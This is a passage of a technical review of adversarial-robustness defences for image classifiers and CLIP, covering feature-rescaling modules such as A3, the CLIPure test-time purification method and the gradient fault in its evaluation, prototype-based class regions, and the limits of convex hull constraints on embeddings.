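If the activations add up to 1,000 and the masked channels account for half of that, f is 0.90. Attenuation then multiplies the masked channels by 0.10 and the others by 0.90, while amplification multiplies them by 1.90 and 1.10. Without the logarithm, the ratio s₂/s₁ would give f = 0.5, and attenuation would halve every channel, masked or not.

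The mask seems to select channels that are unnecessary for classification. Keeping only the masked channels reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 32.4%, while keeping only the others left it at 85.0%.

#### The ranking loss

The deployed network uses only attenuation. Amplification supplies a bad example during training, through the ranking loss

L_rank = max(CE(attacked image, attenuated) − CE(clean image, amplified), 0)

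where CE is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class. Suppose the attenuated network gives the correct class 40% on an attacked image, and the amplified network gives it 80% on the clean image. The losses are 0.92 and 0.22, so the penalty is 0.69. Training can reduce it by making the attenuated network better or the amplified one worse. Once the attenuated network has the lower loss, the penalty is zero and training stops pushing the two apart.

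A second loss compares the direction of the class scores, pulling the attenuated scores for an attacked image towards those for the clean image and away from the amplified ones. Removing the ranking loss lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.28% to 45.41%, and removing the second loss instead lowered it to 46.70%.

The amplified network scored 45.92% under AutoAttack, higher than the 44.28% of a network trained without A3, so it is a weak example of poor robustness.

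### The modules under the same attacks

Gonçalves and colleagues compared A3 with seven other defences, each added to standard adversarial training. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with the change from adversarial training alone in brackets.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
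| CAS | 82.45 | 50.02 (+0.90) | 43.40 (−0.88) |
| CIFS | 80.62 | 51.30 (+2.18) | 43.65 (−0.63) |
| FTA2C | 82.35 | 52.03 (+2.91) | 45.42 (+1.14) |
| EMFF | 81.82 | 51.04 (+1.92) | 45.84 (+1.56) |
| FSR | 82.78 | 51.45 (+2.33) | 45.92 (+1.64) |
| FPCM | 85.51 | 49.92 (+0.80) | 46.14 (+1.86) |
| RiFT | 85.57 | 50.79 (+1.67) | 46.21 (+1.93) |
| A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 (+9.54) | 47.28 (+3.00) |

FTA2C extends FSR by aligning the features of clean and attacked images. EMFF combines features from several layers according to how uncertain they are, and FPCM adjusts the balance between low and high frequencies in the features. RiFT fine-tunes weights that the network already has, so it isn't really a module, but it beat every module except A3 and had the best clean accuracy of all.

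A3's designers ran this comparison, so they had an interest in the result, though they used the other groups' code and recommended settings. They measured smaller gains for FSR than its own designers had. Under AutoAttack, FSR's gain was 1.64 points instead of 2.30 with standard adversarial training, and 0.52 instead of 1.64 with TRADES, a variant that also uses clean images in the loss.

The paper reports no repeated runs, and FSR, EMFF, FPCM and RiFT lie within 0.4 points of one another, so their order could easily change with another round of training. A3's lead of about one point is somewhat more reliable because it recurs elsewhere. Gonçalves and colleagues tested two networks on three datasets with three kinds of adversarial training, and A3 had the highest AutoAttack accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations. Both exceptions used a WideResNet-34-10 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of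 ImageNet.

With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, A3 also raised the accuracy of the larger WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack from 48.18% to 51.62%, while FSR raised it by only 0.62 points. On CIFAR-100, FSR lowered the same network's robust accuracy from 23.70% to 22.28%.

These gains may partly come from a weak baseline. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training, which is called robust overfitting. A module that only slowed this decline would still show a gain after the 100 training passes that both groups used. Neither group compares its module with a plain network stopped at its best point, though this test would be useful and take little compute.

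### Nine points under PGD, three under AutoAttack

A3 raises accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Moving from PGD to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 4.8 points for the plain ResNet-18 and by 11.4 for the one with A3. AutoAttack is harder for any network, but it ought to lower the accuracy of similar networks by similar amounts.

Running PGD for longer doesn't close the gap, since A3 still scored 57.0% after 100 steps. Changing the loss has a larger effect. The C&W attack, which reduces the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, brought A3 down to 52.3% in 30 steps. On the plain network, the results for C&W and 20-step PGD differed by less than a point. PGD with its usual cross-entropy loss therefore seems to be a poor attack on A3 in particular.

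The network's lower confidence may explain this. Attenuation shrinks the class scores, which lowers confidence. Under 20-step PGD, the average confidence of correct predictions was 61%, compared with 80% for the plain network. The cross-entropy gradient pushes towards each wrong class in proportion to the probability the network assigns it. When those probabilities are spread out, PGD pushes towards several classes at once, while C&W concentrates on the nearest one.

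The most revealing test is one in which Gonçalves and colleagues switched A3 off after training and let the features pass through unchanged:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| Trained with A3, switched off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| Trained with A3, switched on | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

Training with A3 improved the underlying network by 2.44 points under both PGD and AutoAttack. Switching the module on added another 7.10 points under PGD but only 0.56 under AutoAttack. So about four-fifths of the AutoAttack gain comes from what the other layers learned, and the rescaling itself helps mainly against PGD.

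Results from moving the module support the same conclusion. With A3 after the first block instead of the last, accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly as high, at 47.02%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 85.27%. But the PGD gain shrank from 9.5 points to 3.0. Only pooling and one linear layer follow the last block, so rescaling there affects the class scores almost directly, whereas rescaling after the first block has to pass through many more layers.

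#### Tests that adapt to the module

Gonçalves and colleagues checked for misleading gradients in three ways. Accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and as the perturbation budget grew, and the black-box part of AutoAttack was weaker than the parts that use gradients. Kim and colleagues ran much the same checks on FSR. Passing these checks doesn't rule out that an attack designed for the module would succeed, and neither group reports trying one.

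Some such attacks would be easy to try on A3. An attacker could multiply the class scores by a constant before computing the PGD loss, which restores the network's confidence without changing any prediction. They could also compute perturbations with the module switched off and apply them to the full network, which has the same weights apart from the module. If those perturbations also fooled the full network, most of the extra PGD gain would disappear.

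Gonçalves and colleagues don't say whether A3's mask is still random at test time, whereas Kim and colleagues fix the noise in FSR's mask after training. If A3's mask is still random, an attack used to test the network has to average over the noise, or the test may underestimate the damage an attacker can do.

Until someone runs these tests, the AutoAttack figure is the better estimate of A3's robustness, though it is still only an upper bound. It makes sense to discount PGD results for this kind of module because CAS and CIFS both scored higher than plain adversarial training under PGD but lower under AutoAttack.

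### How the gains compare with the leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In its table for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the network in 32nd place was a WideResNet-34-10 trained with 10 million extra synthetic images. It had 60.27% robust accuracy and 86.68% clean accuracy. The same architecture with A3 had almost identical clean accuracy, 86.64%, but its robust accuracy was nearly nine points lower. The training recipes differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that adding data improves robustness much more than using a better module does.

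The best results are much higher. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71%, three points above the previous record, a gain as large as A3's over a plain ResNet-18. The improvement came from more computation, better synthetic images and a better balance between network size and the amount of data.

Modules may still improve the highest-ranked networks. *MeanSparse* (2024) takes an adversarially trained network and inserts an operator before each activation function to remove small variations around a channel's average value. It reports improvements on the best RobustBench results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Kim and colleagues and Gonçalves and colleagues tested their modules only on networks trained without extra data, so it is unknown whether FSR or A3 would improve a network that starts above 70%.

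There is also less left to restore at that level. In the 2024 scaling study, people also misclassified many of the attacked images that the best network got wrong. A perturbation that hides the object from a person may have removed the information a restorer would need.

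## Restoring the embedding at test time in a vision-language model

Unlike FSR and A3, which must be trained together with the network from the start, CLIPure needs no training. It takes an image's embedding, estimates how plausible that embedding is, and adjusts it in ten steps to raise the estimate. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reported 91.1% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, far above earlier defences. However, the attack used in that test had a programming fault, and a corrected attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

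The method works on CLIP, a model whose image encoder and text encoder map images and captions into a shared embedding space. CLIP gives an image the class of the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

### Two estimates of plausibility

Both variants of CLIPure use a neutral caption, "a photo of a.", which leaves out the class name. Here z is the image's embedding, c is the neutral caption's embedding, and s(z) is the plausibility score, which stands in for the log-probability of z among clean embeddings.

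CLIPure-Diff gets its score from the diffusion prior in DALL-E 2, an image generator. This prior is a network that learned to remove random noise from CLIP image embeddings. CLIPure-Diff adds noise ε to the embedding and asks the prior to predict it:

s(z) = −‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖²

Here z_t is the noisy embedding, t sets the amount of noise and ε_θ is the prior's prediction. The prior should predict the noise well if the embedding resembles those it was trained on, and badly otherwise.

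CLIPure-Cos skips the generative model and uses the similarity to the neutral caption:

s(z) = cos(z, c)

The idea is that an ordinary photograph should have an embedding fairly close to a caption that just means "photo".

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for working on embeddings instead of pixels. They derive a lower bound on what they call "purification risk", and this bound falls as clean and attacked images become easier to tell apart. On 512 ImageNet images, the difference between the two was several orders of magnitude larger in CLIP's embedding space than in pixel space. But the actual risk can be high even when its lower bound is low. The attacked images also came from an attack on undefended CLIP, whereas an attacker who knows about the score can look for images whose embeddings seem ordinary.

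### Turning the embedding

CLIPure splits the embedding into a length r and a direction u, so that z = r · u, and updates only the direction:

u ← u + η · ∂s/∂u, then z ← r · u

The method rescales u to length 1 before each step and uses a step size η of 30. CLIP ignores length when it compares an image with a caption, so changing the length can't correct a wrong class. Zhang and colleagues also tried updating the whole vector, but robust accuracy on ImageNet stayed around 10% or below.

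For CLIPure-Cos, with c scaled to length 1, the gradient is

∂s/∂u = c − cos(u, c) · u

Suppose the embedding points along u = (1, 0) and the neutral caption along c = (0.6, 0.8), which is 53° away. Their similarity is 0.6, so the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 · (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Adding 30 times this to u gives (1, 24), which points 88° from the starting direction, well past the caption. The second step overshoots in the other direction and ends 1° from the start. After all ten steps, the embedding has turned by only 4°.

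In a later version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues say that CLIPure-Cos keeps its accuracy on clean images because of this back-and-forth motion. They prove that the gradient is always perpendicular to the embedding, so each step moves the embedding sideways, and an even number of large steps brings it back close to its original direction.

The return is less exact when the image starts further from the caption. With a similarity of 0.15, the same arithmetic turns the embedding by 24°. Even then, CLIPure-Cos can do little to repair an attack. Every step stays in the plane that contains u and c, so the final direction is a · u + b · c for some numbers a and b, both positive in these two examples. The similarity to the caption of class k is then

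a · cos(u, k) + b · cos(c, k)

The first term is the original similarity times a constant, so it keeps any change the attacker made. The second measures how close the neutral caption is to the class caption, and the image affects it only through b. If the neutral caption is about equally close to every class, the ranking of the classes hardly changes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 13 versions of CLIP and similar models, CLIPure-Cos changed clean accuracy on ImageNet by at most 1.4 points.

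### The results as first reported

The evaluation used two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack, with 100 iterations each, on 1,000 images per dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the time per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card.

| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, ε = 4 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 95.2 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.36 ms |
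| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2 | 88.0 | 73.1 | 65.0 | 10 ms |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6 | 91.1 | 76.3 | 72.6 | 0.41 ms |

The best earlier defences in the comparison had 75.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 59.6% on ImageNet. CLIPure-Cos added only 14% to CLIP's running time, while DiffPure, which cleans the image itself with a diffusion model, took 2.2 seconds per image.

Some of the results suggested that the gradients used in the attacks were faulty. On CIFAR-10, CLIPure-Cos had 91.1% accuracy at both ε = 4 and ε = 8. On a dataset of car models, CLIPure-Diff's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.3% when ε increased from 2 to 4, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to randomness in the diffusion prior. They left out Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. If it had lowered accuracy more than the gradient attacks did, they would have known that the gradients were faulty.

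### The missing second derivative

An attacker who knows about CLIPure needs to know how a change in the image alters the embedding after purification. Each purification step already contains a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate that gradient, which requires second derivatives. Leaving aside the rescaling, the change passes through one step as

∂u_new/∂u = I + η · ∇²s(u)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²s holds the second derivatives of the score. PyTorch, the software library that Zhang and colleagues used, discards the second term unless the programmer turns on an option called create_graph. They left it off, so the attack treated each correction as a constant that didn't depend on the image.

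With a step size of 30, the discarded term is the larger of the two. In the worked example, if a small change to the embedding is at right angles to both u and c, the first step multiplies it by 1 − 30 × 0.6 = −17, which reverses it and makes it 17 times larger. The faulty attack is based on the assumption that the change passes through unaltered.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeated the test with the option on. Zhang and colleagues have since added a notice to their paper that the original results don't come from a genuine adaptive attack, along with new tests of their own. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8:

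| Test | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, incomplete gradients (original) | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| AutoAttack, full gradients (Wesego and Rooshenas) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Square Attack (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.7 | 74.6 |

Undefended CLIP scored 4.1% under Square Attack, so CLIPure-Cos gave no protection even against an attacker without gradients. CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.9% over 13 datasets under the same attack, but this may not mean that it repairs embeddings well, because its randomness also hinders the attack. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that lower the correct class's lead. CLIPure-Diff draws fresh random noise on every run, which makes it harder to tell whether a change has lowered that lead.

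Zhang and colleagues also attacked CLIPure-Diff with BPDA, which replaces a hard-to-compute gradient with a simple approximation, and its accuracy fell to 0.1% on a dataset they don't name. They conclude that both variants are fundamentally vulnerable to attackers with access to the model.

The rest of the revised paper doesn't fully reflect this. A table still lists CLIPure-Diff at 94.6% under BPDA, and Zhang and colleagues call that variant "exceedingly robust" in their closing summary. They also claim a gain of 56 points under Square Attack over FARE and TeCoA, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. These scored 77.7% and 79.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images in the original tests, but both score 95.51% in the new ones, and their clean accuracies match on all 13 datasets. Zhang and colleagues may have tested ordinary CLIP by mistake, in which case the 56 points are the gain over an undefended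 model.

The original claims had already spread before the re-test by Wesego and Rooshenas. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for vision-language models published nine months earlier, credits CLIPure-Cos with opening a new paradigm and making test-time defence much more practical.

### Other test-time defences for CLIP

CLIPure adjusts every embedding it receives. Several other defences first check for signs of an attack, often by adding noise to the image and measuring how the embedding changes. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes one of these, Test-Time Counter Attack, which adds weak noise and treats an unusually small change in the embedding as a sign of an attack. It then perturbs such images to counter the attack.

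Other methods choose the direction of the repair by observing how the embedding responds to noise or small edits to the image. Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* that adding Gaussian noise to attacked images greatly improved CLIP's accuracy. Their method, AOM, uses the noisy versions as anchors and moves the embedding along a path towards cleaner embeddings. They report an average gain of 9.77% in robust accuracy over 16 datasets. *ATAC* makes altered copies of the image, measures how each alteration shifts the embedding, and corrects the embedding according to how well the shifts agree in direction.

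Designers of these defences also seem to have overestimated them. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, an ICML 2026 paper, re-tested six recent test-time defences for CLIP and found that all six fail under basic adaptive attacks. Each defence decides whether to change CLIP's prediction from a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images. The paper's new attack, CLIP-MAD, targets this assumed difference and markedly reduced the robustness of a range of defences across 13 datasets. Carlini and Wagner had broken detectors in much the same way nine years earlier, by including the detector in the attack.

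*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) identifies a separate evaluation error, which it calls "label leakage". Evaluators often attack every test image, including those that CLIP already misclassifies. The attack pushes such an image's embedding further from the correct class. A defence that reverses the push may move the embedding past its original position and into the correct class. The evaluator then counts this as a restoration, although there was no correct classification to restore. As in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described, the attack reveals information about the correct class.

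The effect could be large because CLIP often misclassifies images. Zhang and colleagues measured CLIP's clean accuracy on a dataset of aircraft models at 31.8%, so more than two-thirds of the images could produce this kind of false credit. *ReACT-CLIP* avoids the problem by attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. According to the paper, neither AOM nor a similar method called Defend-CLIP corrected for label leakage in its published results.

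### A preference instead of a boundary

CLIPure's score and RaCNN's hull both move an embedding towards familiar ones. The score, which the model learned from data, ranks every possible embedding without ruling any out, and the step size and number of steps determine how far an embedding moves. The hull is set by chosen examples, and RaCNN can't produce a feature outside it.

Because CLIPure uses a score, it stores no images and runs no search, and it can handle an unusual photograph that no small set of neighbours would surround. But an embedding can be plausible and still belong to the wrong class. The neutral caption names no class, so an embedding typical of dogs can score as well as one typical of cats. If an attacker makes a cat's embedding look like an ordinary dog's, the score provides no basis for correcting it. A hull has the same problem when the neighbours are all dogs, but the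 designer can at least list the neighbours and check them.

CLIPure-Cos also happens to produce a convex combination, apart from a change of length. In the worked example, the final direction is about 92% original embedding and 8% neutral caption. One corner of the convex hull is the attacked embedding, so staying inside the hull offers no protection.

A strict boundary can also exclude the best repair. Wesego and Rooshenas's own defence, TARO, cleans the image with a diffusion model and combines two denoised versions of it. The fine version f comes from light noise and keeps detail, while the coarse version g comes from heavy noise and removes more of the attack. The target is

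g + γ · (f − g)

This is a convex combination of the two when γ is between 0 and 1, but it lies beyond f, outside their convex hull, when γ is above 1. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, with gradients averaged over TARO's random noise. The ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| γ | Clean | ℓ∞, ε = 8 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
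| 0.5 | 82.3 | 73.6 | 57.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.5 | 85.9 | 63.4 |
| 1.5 | 93.1 | 87.0 | 69.3 |
| 2.0 | 93.0 | 79.7 | 72.9 |
| 3.0 | 91.5 | 55.8 | 66.3 |

The best target against the ℓ2 attack was well outside the hull. Against the ℓ∞ attack, a target slightly outside the hull made little difference, and one far outside did serious harm. These figures are probably too high because the PGD attack approximated the gradient through the purification steps. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through every step on 128 images, this version of TARO had an accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 88.3% in their main PGD test.

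## What a convex hull constraint guarantees

Whether a convex hull constraint protects against adversarial perturbations depends on which points form the hull and how the designer uses it. IDFR draws training inputs from a hull but does not constrain its output. RaCNN keeps every output feature inside the convex hull of that feature's neighbours, while TARO often did better with a target outside a hull. Other designers train the encoder so that the features of each class fill their own compact convex region.

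A convex hull provides one firm guarantee. If a linear head classifies every embedding in a set as a cat, it also classifies every weighted average of them as a cat. But a point inside a hull may be unlike any real feature, and an attacker can move a feature to a part of the hull that belongs to the wrong class. Almost all natural embeddings lie outside the hull of the training embeddings, so a strict constraint alters the embeddings of clean images too.

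### A separate region for each class

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, attributed adversarial examples to different classes lying close together in feature space. They tried to confine the features of each class to a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces, in any number of dimensions) far from those of the other classes. Their network has no restorer, since features that stayed in their class's region under attack would need no repair.

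Each class j has a centre c_j, which the network learns during training. For an image with feature f and correct class y, among k classes, the "prototype conformity loss" is

L_PC = ‖f − c_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_(j≠y) ( ‖f − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

The first term pulls the feature towards its own centre. The sum pushes it away from the other centres and pushes the centres apart. Training adds this expression to the usual cross-entropy loss.

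In the ResNet-110 used for CIFAR-10, the loss acts after the second and third of the network's three groups of residual blocks, and after the fully connected layer that follows them. With the loss only after the fully connected layer, the network kept 13.6% accuracy under PGD. Adding the loss after the third group raised this to 20.7%, and adding it after the second group as well raised it to 27.2%. Applying the loss only after the first layer gave no robustness and cut clean accuracy from 90.8% to 74.3%, presumably because such early features don't yet separate the classes.

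These are the reported accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at a budget of 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, or about 7.7 on the 0–255 scale:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 90.8 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With the new loss | 90.5 | 67.7 | 32.6 | 27.2 |
| With the new loss and adversarial training | 91.9 | 74.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 |

#### From 47% to 0.3%

Mustafa and colleagues tested their defence against an adaptive attack that used the learned centres and the full training loss. The attack lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.1 points without adversarial training and by 2 points with it. The HGD and IDFR papers report no adaptive attack, and IDFR's results failed the three sanity tests that Mustafa and colleagues' results passed.

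Croce and Hein (2020) retested the defence at ε = 8 in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. The defence's accuracy was 89.16% on clean images and 0.28% under AutoAttack. Aleksander Madry and colleagues' network, which used ordinary adversarial training, had 44.04% accuracy in the same test. Mustafa and colleagues had reported that the defence beat that network by ten points under PGD at a budget of about 5.

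It's unclear which version of the model Croce and Hein tested, or whether it had gone through adversarial training. They list a clean accuracy of 89.16% and a previously reported robust accuracy of 32.32%, but neither figure appears in the paper by Mustafa and colleagues.

Judging by the results of the individual attacks, the original attack probably didn't follow the gradients far enough. Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel that started at one end of its permitted range could get no further than the middle. Croce and Hein's version, which uses the same cross-entropy loss but takes 100 steps and adjusts their size automatically, left 8.16% accuracy on its own. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 33.91%. If hidden gradients had been the main problem, Square Attack should have done better than the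 gradient attacks, but it did much worse, so the gradients were usable.

#### A gap without a scale

Mustafa and colleagues support their loss with a geometric argument. Suppose no attack within the budget can move a feature by more than λ. If features from different classes are always more than 2λ apart, an attacked image of a cat and an attacked image of a dog can never have the same feature, so a suitable classification head could tell them apart.

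The argument is sound, but training doesn't enforce its condition. The loss doesn't measure λ, and it keeps falling as the distances grow. Suppose two classes have centres at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and an image of the first class has the feature (1, 0). The loss is 1 − (9 + 10) = −18. If the encoder doubles every feature and centre, the loss falls to −36 and the gap between the classes doubles. But an attack that moved the feature by 6, past the midpoint between the centres, now moves it by 12, past the new midpoint, so the network is no more robust.

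Other parts of the training may limit this growth. Even so, a wide gap between classes is useful only if it is large compared with how far an attack can move a feature, and attacks can move features very far, as the VGG-16 measurements in the first section showed.

### When an average keeps its class

A linear head computes a score w_j · h + b_j for each class j, where h is the embedding, w_j is a vector of weights and b_j is a constant. The head chooses class y if y's score beats every other, which means that the margin

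m_j(h) = (w_y − w_j) · h + (b_y − b_j)

is positive for every rival j. For a single rival, the embeddings that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. An embedding has to satisfy the condition for all rivals at once, so the region of class y is an intersection of half-spaces.

Now take embeddings h₁, …, h_n from this region and average them with weights α₁, …, α_n that are non-negative and sum to one. Because the weights sum to one, the constant b_y − b_j comes through the averaging unchanged, and

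m_j(Σ α_i h_i) = Σ α_i m_j(h_i)

Every margin on the right is positive, no weight is negative, and at least one weight is positive, so the sum is positive. This holds for every other class j, so the head assigns the average to class y. The whole convex hull of the embeddings therefore lies inside the region of class y. The margin of the average is also at least the smallest margin among the embeddings being averaged.

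The proof covers another common kind of head. Mustafa and colleagues also describe a version of their network that chooses the class with the nearest centre. The squared distance from h to a centre is

‖h − c_j‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 c_j · h + ‖c_j‖²

and the term ‖h‖² is the same for every class. Choosing the nearest centre therefore amounts to choosing the highest value of 2 c_j · h − ‖c_j‖², which is a linear score.

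#### One misclassified embedding

The proof requires that the head already classify every embedding in the average correctly. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, the score for "cat" and the score for "dog". A and B are embeddings of cat images that the head classifies correctly, and C is the embedding of an adversarially perturbed cat image.

| Embedding | Position | Cat score minus dog score | Class |
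|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 3 | cat |
| B | (3, 2) | 1 | cat |
| C | (0, 5) | −5 | dog |
| Half A, half B | (3.5, 1.5) | 2 | cat |
| 40% A, 40% B, 20% C | (2.8, 2.2) | 0.6 | cat |
| One-third of each | (2.33, 2.67) | −0.33 | dog |

A mixture keeps the right class as long as its misclassified part has less than a/(a + b) of the weight, where a is the margin of the correctly classified part and −b is the margin of the misclassified part. When C is added to an even mixture of A and B, the limit is 2/7, or about 29%, so a small share of C does no harm but an equal share, one third, changes the class. The further an attack has pushed an embedding into the wrong region, the less weight it can have before the mixture is misclassified. An average of neighbours in RaCNN can fail in the same way, because a minority of neighbours classified as dogs by large margins can outweigh a majority classified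 as cats by small ones.

#### Non-linear layers after the average

The proof also fails if non-linear layers come between the average and the class scores. Suppose the head computes the cat score as

ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

where h₁ and h₂ are now the two coordinates of a single embedding, and gives "dog" a fixed score of 1. The embeddings (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have a cat score of 4, so the head classifies both as cats. Their midpoint, (2, 2), has a cat score of 0, so the head classifies it as a dog. The region for cats is in two pieces with a strip of dogs between them.

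The guarantee applies only where a single linear layer follows the average. PeerNets average features in the middle of a network, and many non-linear layers follow, so the class of the average is not guaranteed. IDFR's mixtures have no guaranteed class either, because they pass through the restorer first.

### Inside the hull but unlike any real feature

Suppose the embeddings of cats fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and those of dogs fill a similar disc around (10, 0). The midpoint, (5, 0), lies in the convex hull of all the embeddings, but it is 4 away from the nearest embedding of a training photograph. The point (0, 1.2) lies outside the hull but is only 0.2 from the nearest cat embedding. A rule that accepts only points inside the hull would wrongly accept (5, 0) and wrongly reject (0, 1.2).

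*Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) makes a similar objection to a strict boundary. A point is either inside a hull or outside it, but a prediction for a point just outside may still be trustworthy, so the paper looks for a measure of how far outside the point lies.

Separate hulls for each class leave out the space between classes such as cats and dogs, but a single class can also contain gaps. If front and side photographs of cars form two clusters, the midpoint between the clusters is in the hull of cars but may resemble neither view. A hull of near neighbours has the smallest gaps because its corners are close together. RaCNN's local mixup also trains the head on points throughout such hulls, which makes the head's behaviour there more predictable but does not make the points more realistic.

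The loss that Mustafa and colleagues use works against plausibility in this sense, because it pushes the centres apart and so enlarges the empty part of the hull of all the data.

### Inside the hull but in the wrong class

An attacker doesn't have to push a feature out into empty space. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how to make the features of one image imitate those of another. They start from a source image I_s, say a car, and choose a guide image I_g from another class, say a dog. The attack looks for the image I that minimises

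‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖²  subject to  ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ

where φ_k(I) stands for the features of image I at layer k. The result has to stay within δ of the car in every pixel value, while its features move as close as possible to the dog's. Class labels play no part in the optimisation.

Sabour and colleagues used δ = 10 on the 0–255 scale, which produced no obvious change in the images. They attacked CaffeNet at FC7, its second-last fully connected layer, which outputs 4,096 numbers. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, the network never gave the altered image the class of its source, and in 95% of cases it gave it the class of the guide. With other networks and datasets, the figure was 97% to 100%.

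At δ = 10, the feature distance between the altered image and the guide averaged 12% of the original distance between source and guide. For 71% of the pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images, and for 95% they shared at least two.

This is a problem for every kind of hull. If the guide is a training image, its feature is in the hull of all the training data. Projection onto that hull leaves the guide's feature unchanged and never increases distances, so it can't move the attacked feature further from the guide and may move it closer. Using a hull of nearest neighbours doesn't help either if those neighbours are the dogs around the guide.

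Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the altered features looked out of place. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to images near the guide and measured how well each altered image matched it. They also compared the directions from the altered image to its neighbours with the directions from other nearby points. By both measures, the altered images resembled their neighbours. Images made with a standard attack on the class label matched the Gaussian poorly. A plausibility check may therefore look effective against standard attacks but miss an attack that imitates a real image.

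The method often failed on handwritten characters and low-resolution images, where Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. The networks they tested had no adversarial training. The method also works less well on early layers. At CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, the remaining distance at δ = 10 was 66% of the original, compared with 12% at FC7. Imposing a hull early in the network would therefore make the attacker's task harder, but the guarantee for linear heads would no longer apply because many non-linear layers would follow the hull.

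### Most natural embeddings lie outside the training hull

A hull constraint would do little harm to clean images if their features were normally inside the hull. In two or three dimensions, a large training set surrounds most new points. But *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that in high dimensions, most of the volume lies near the boundary. The outermost 5% of a disc's radius contains about 10% of its area. The same fraction of the radius contains 79% of the volume of a 30-dimensional ball, and practically all the volume of a 512-dimensional one. A new point is therefore likely to fall near the edge, with few training points beyond it.

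Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem that gives the number of points needed. For N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull tends to 1 as d grows if N is above

2^(d/2) / d

and tends to 0 if N is below it. With d = 512, the length of a ResNet-18 embedding, this threshold is about 10 to the power 74. Real embeddings don't fill a ball uniformly, so the exact number means little, but no dataset will come anywhere near it.

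#### The test on embeddings

Balestriero and colleagues then tested real embeddings from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They chose 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 coordinates at random and, using only those coordinates, checked how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

| Dataset | Training images | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
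| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Using only 30 coordinates makes the result stronger. An image that lies outside the hull on 30 coordinates also lies outside the full hull, because any weighted average of training embeddings that matched the test embedding on all 512 coordinates would also match it on those 30. The ImageNet row best reflects ordinary use, because the network had trained on those photographs. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds that image classification needs significant extrapolation in a feature space of only 64 dimensions.

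The number of points needed for a convex hull to contain new samples depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. It doesn't help much if the data vary in only a few ways. Balestriero and colleagues generated points along a single curve that bent through many dimensions, and still needed exponentially more points as the number of dimensions grew.

#### A reply from a smaller space

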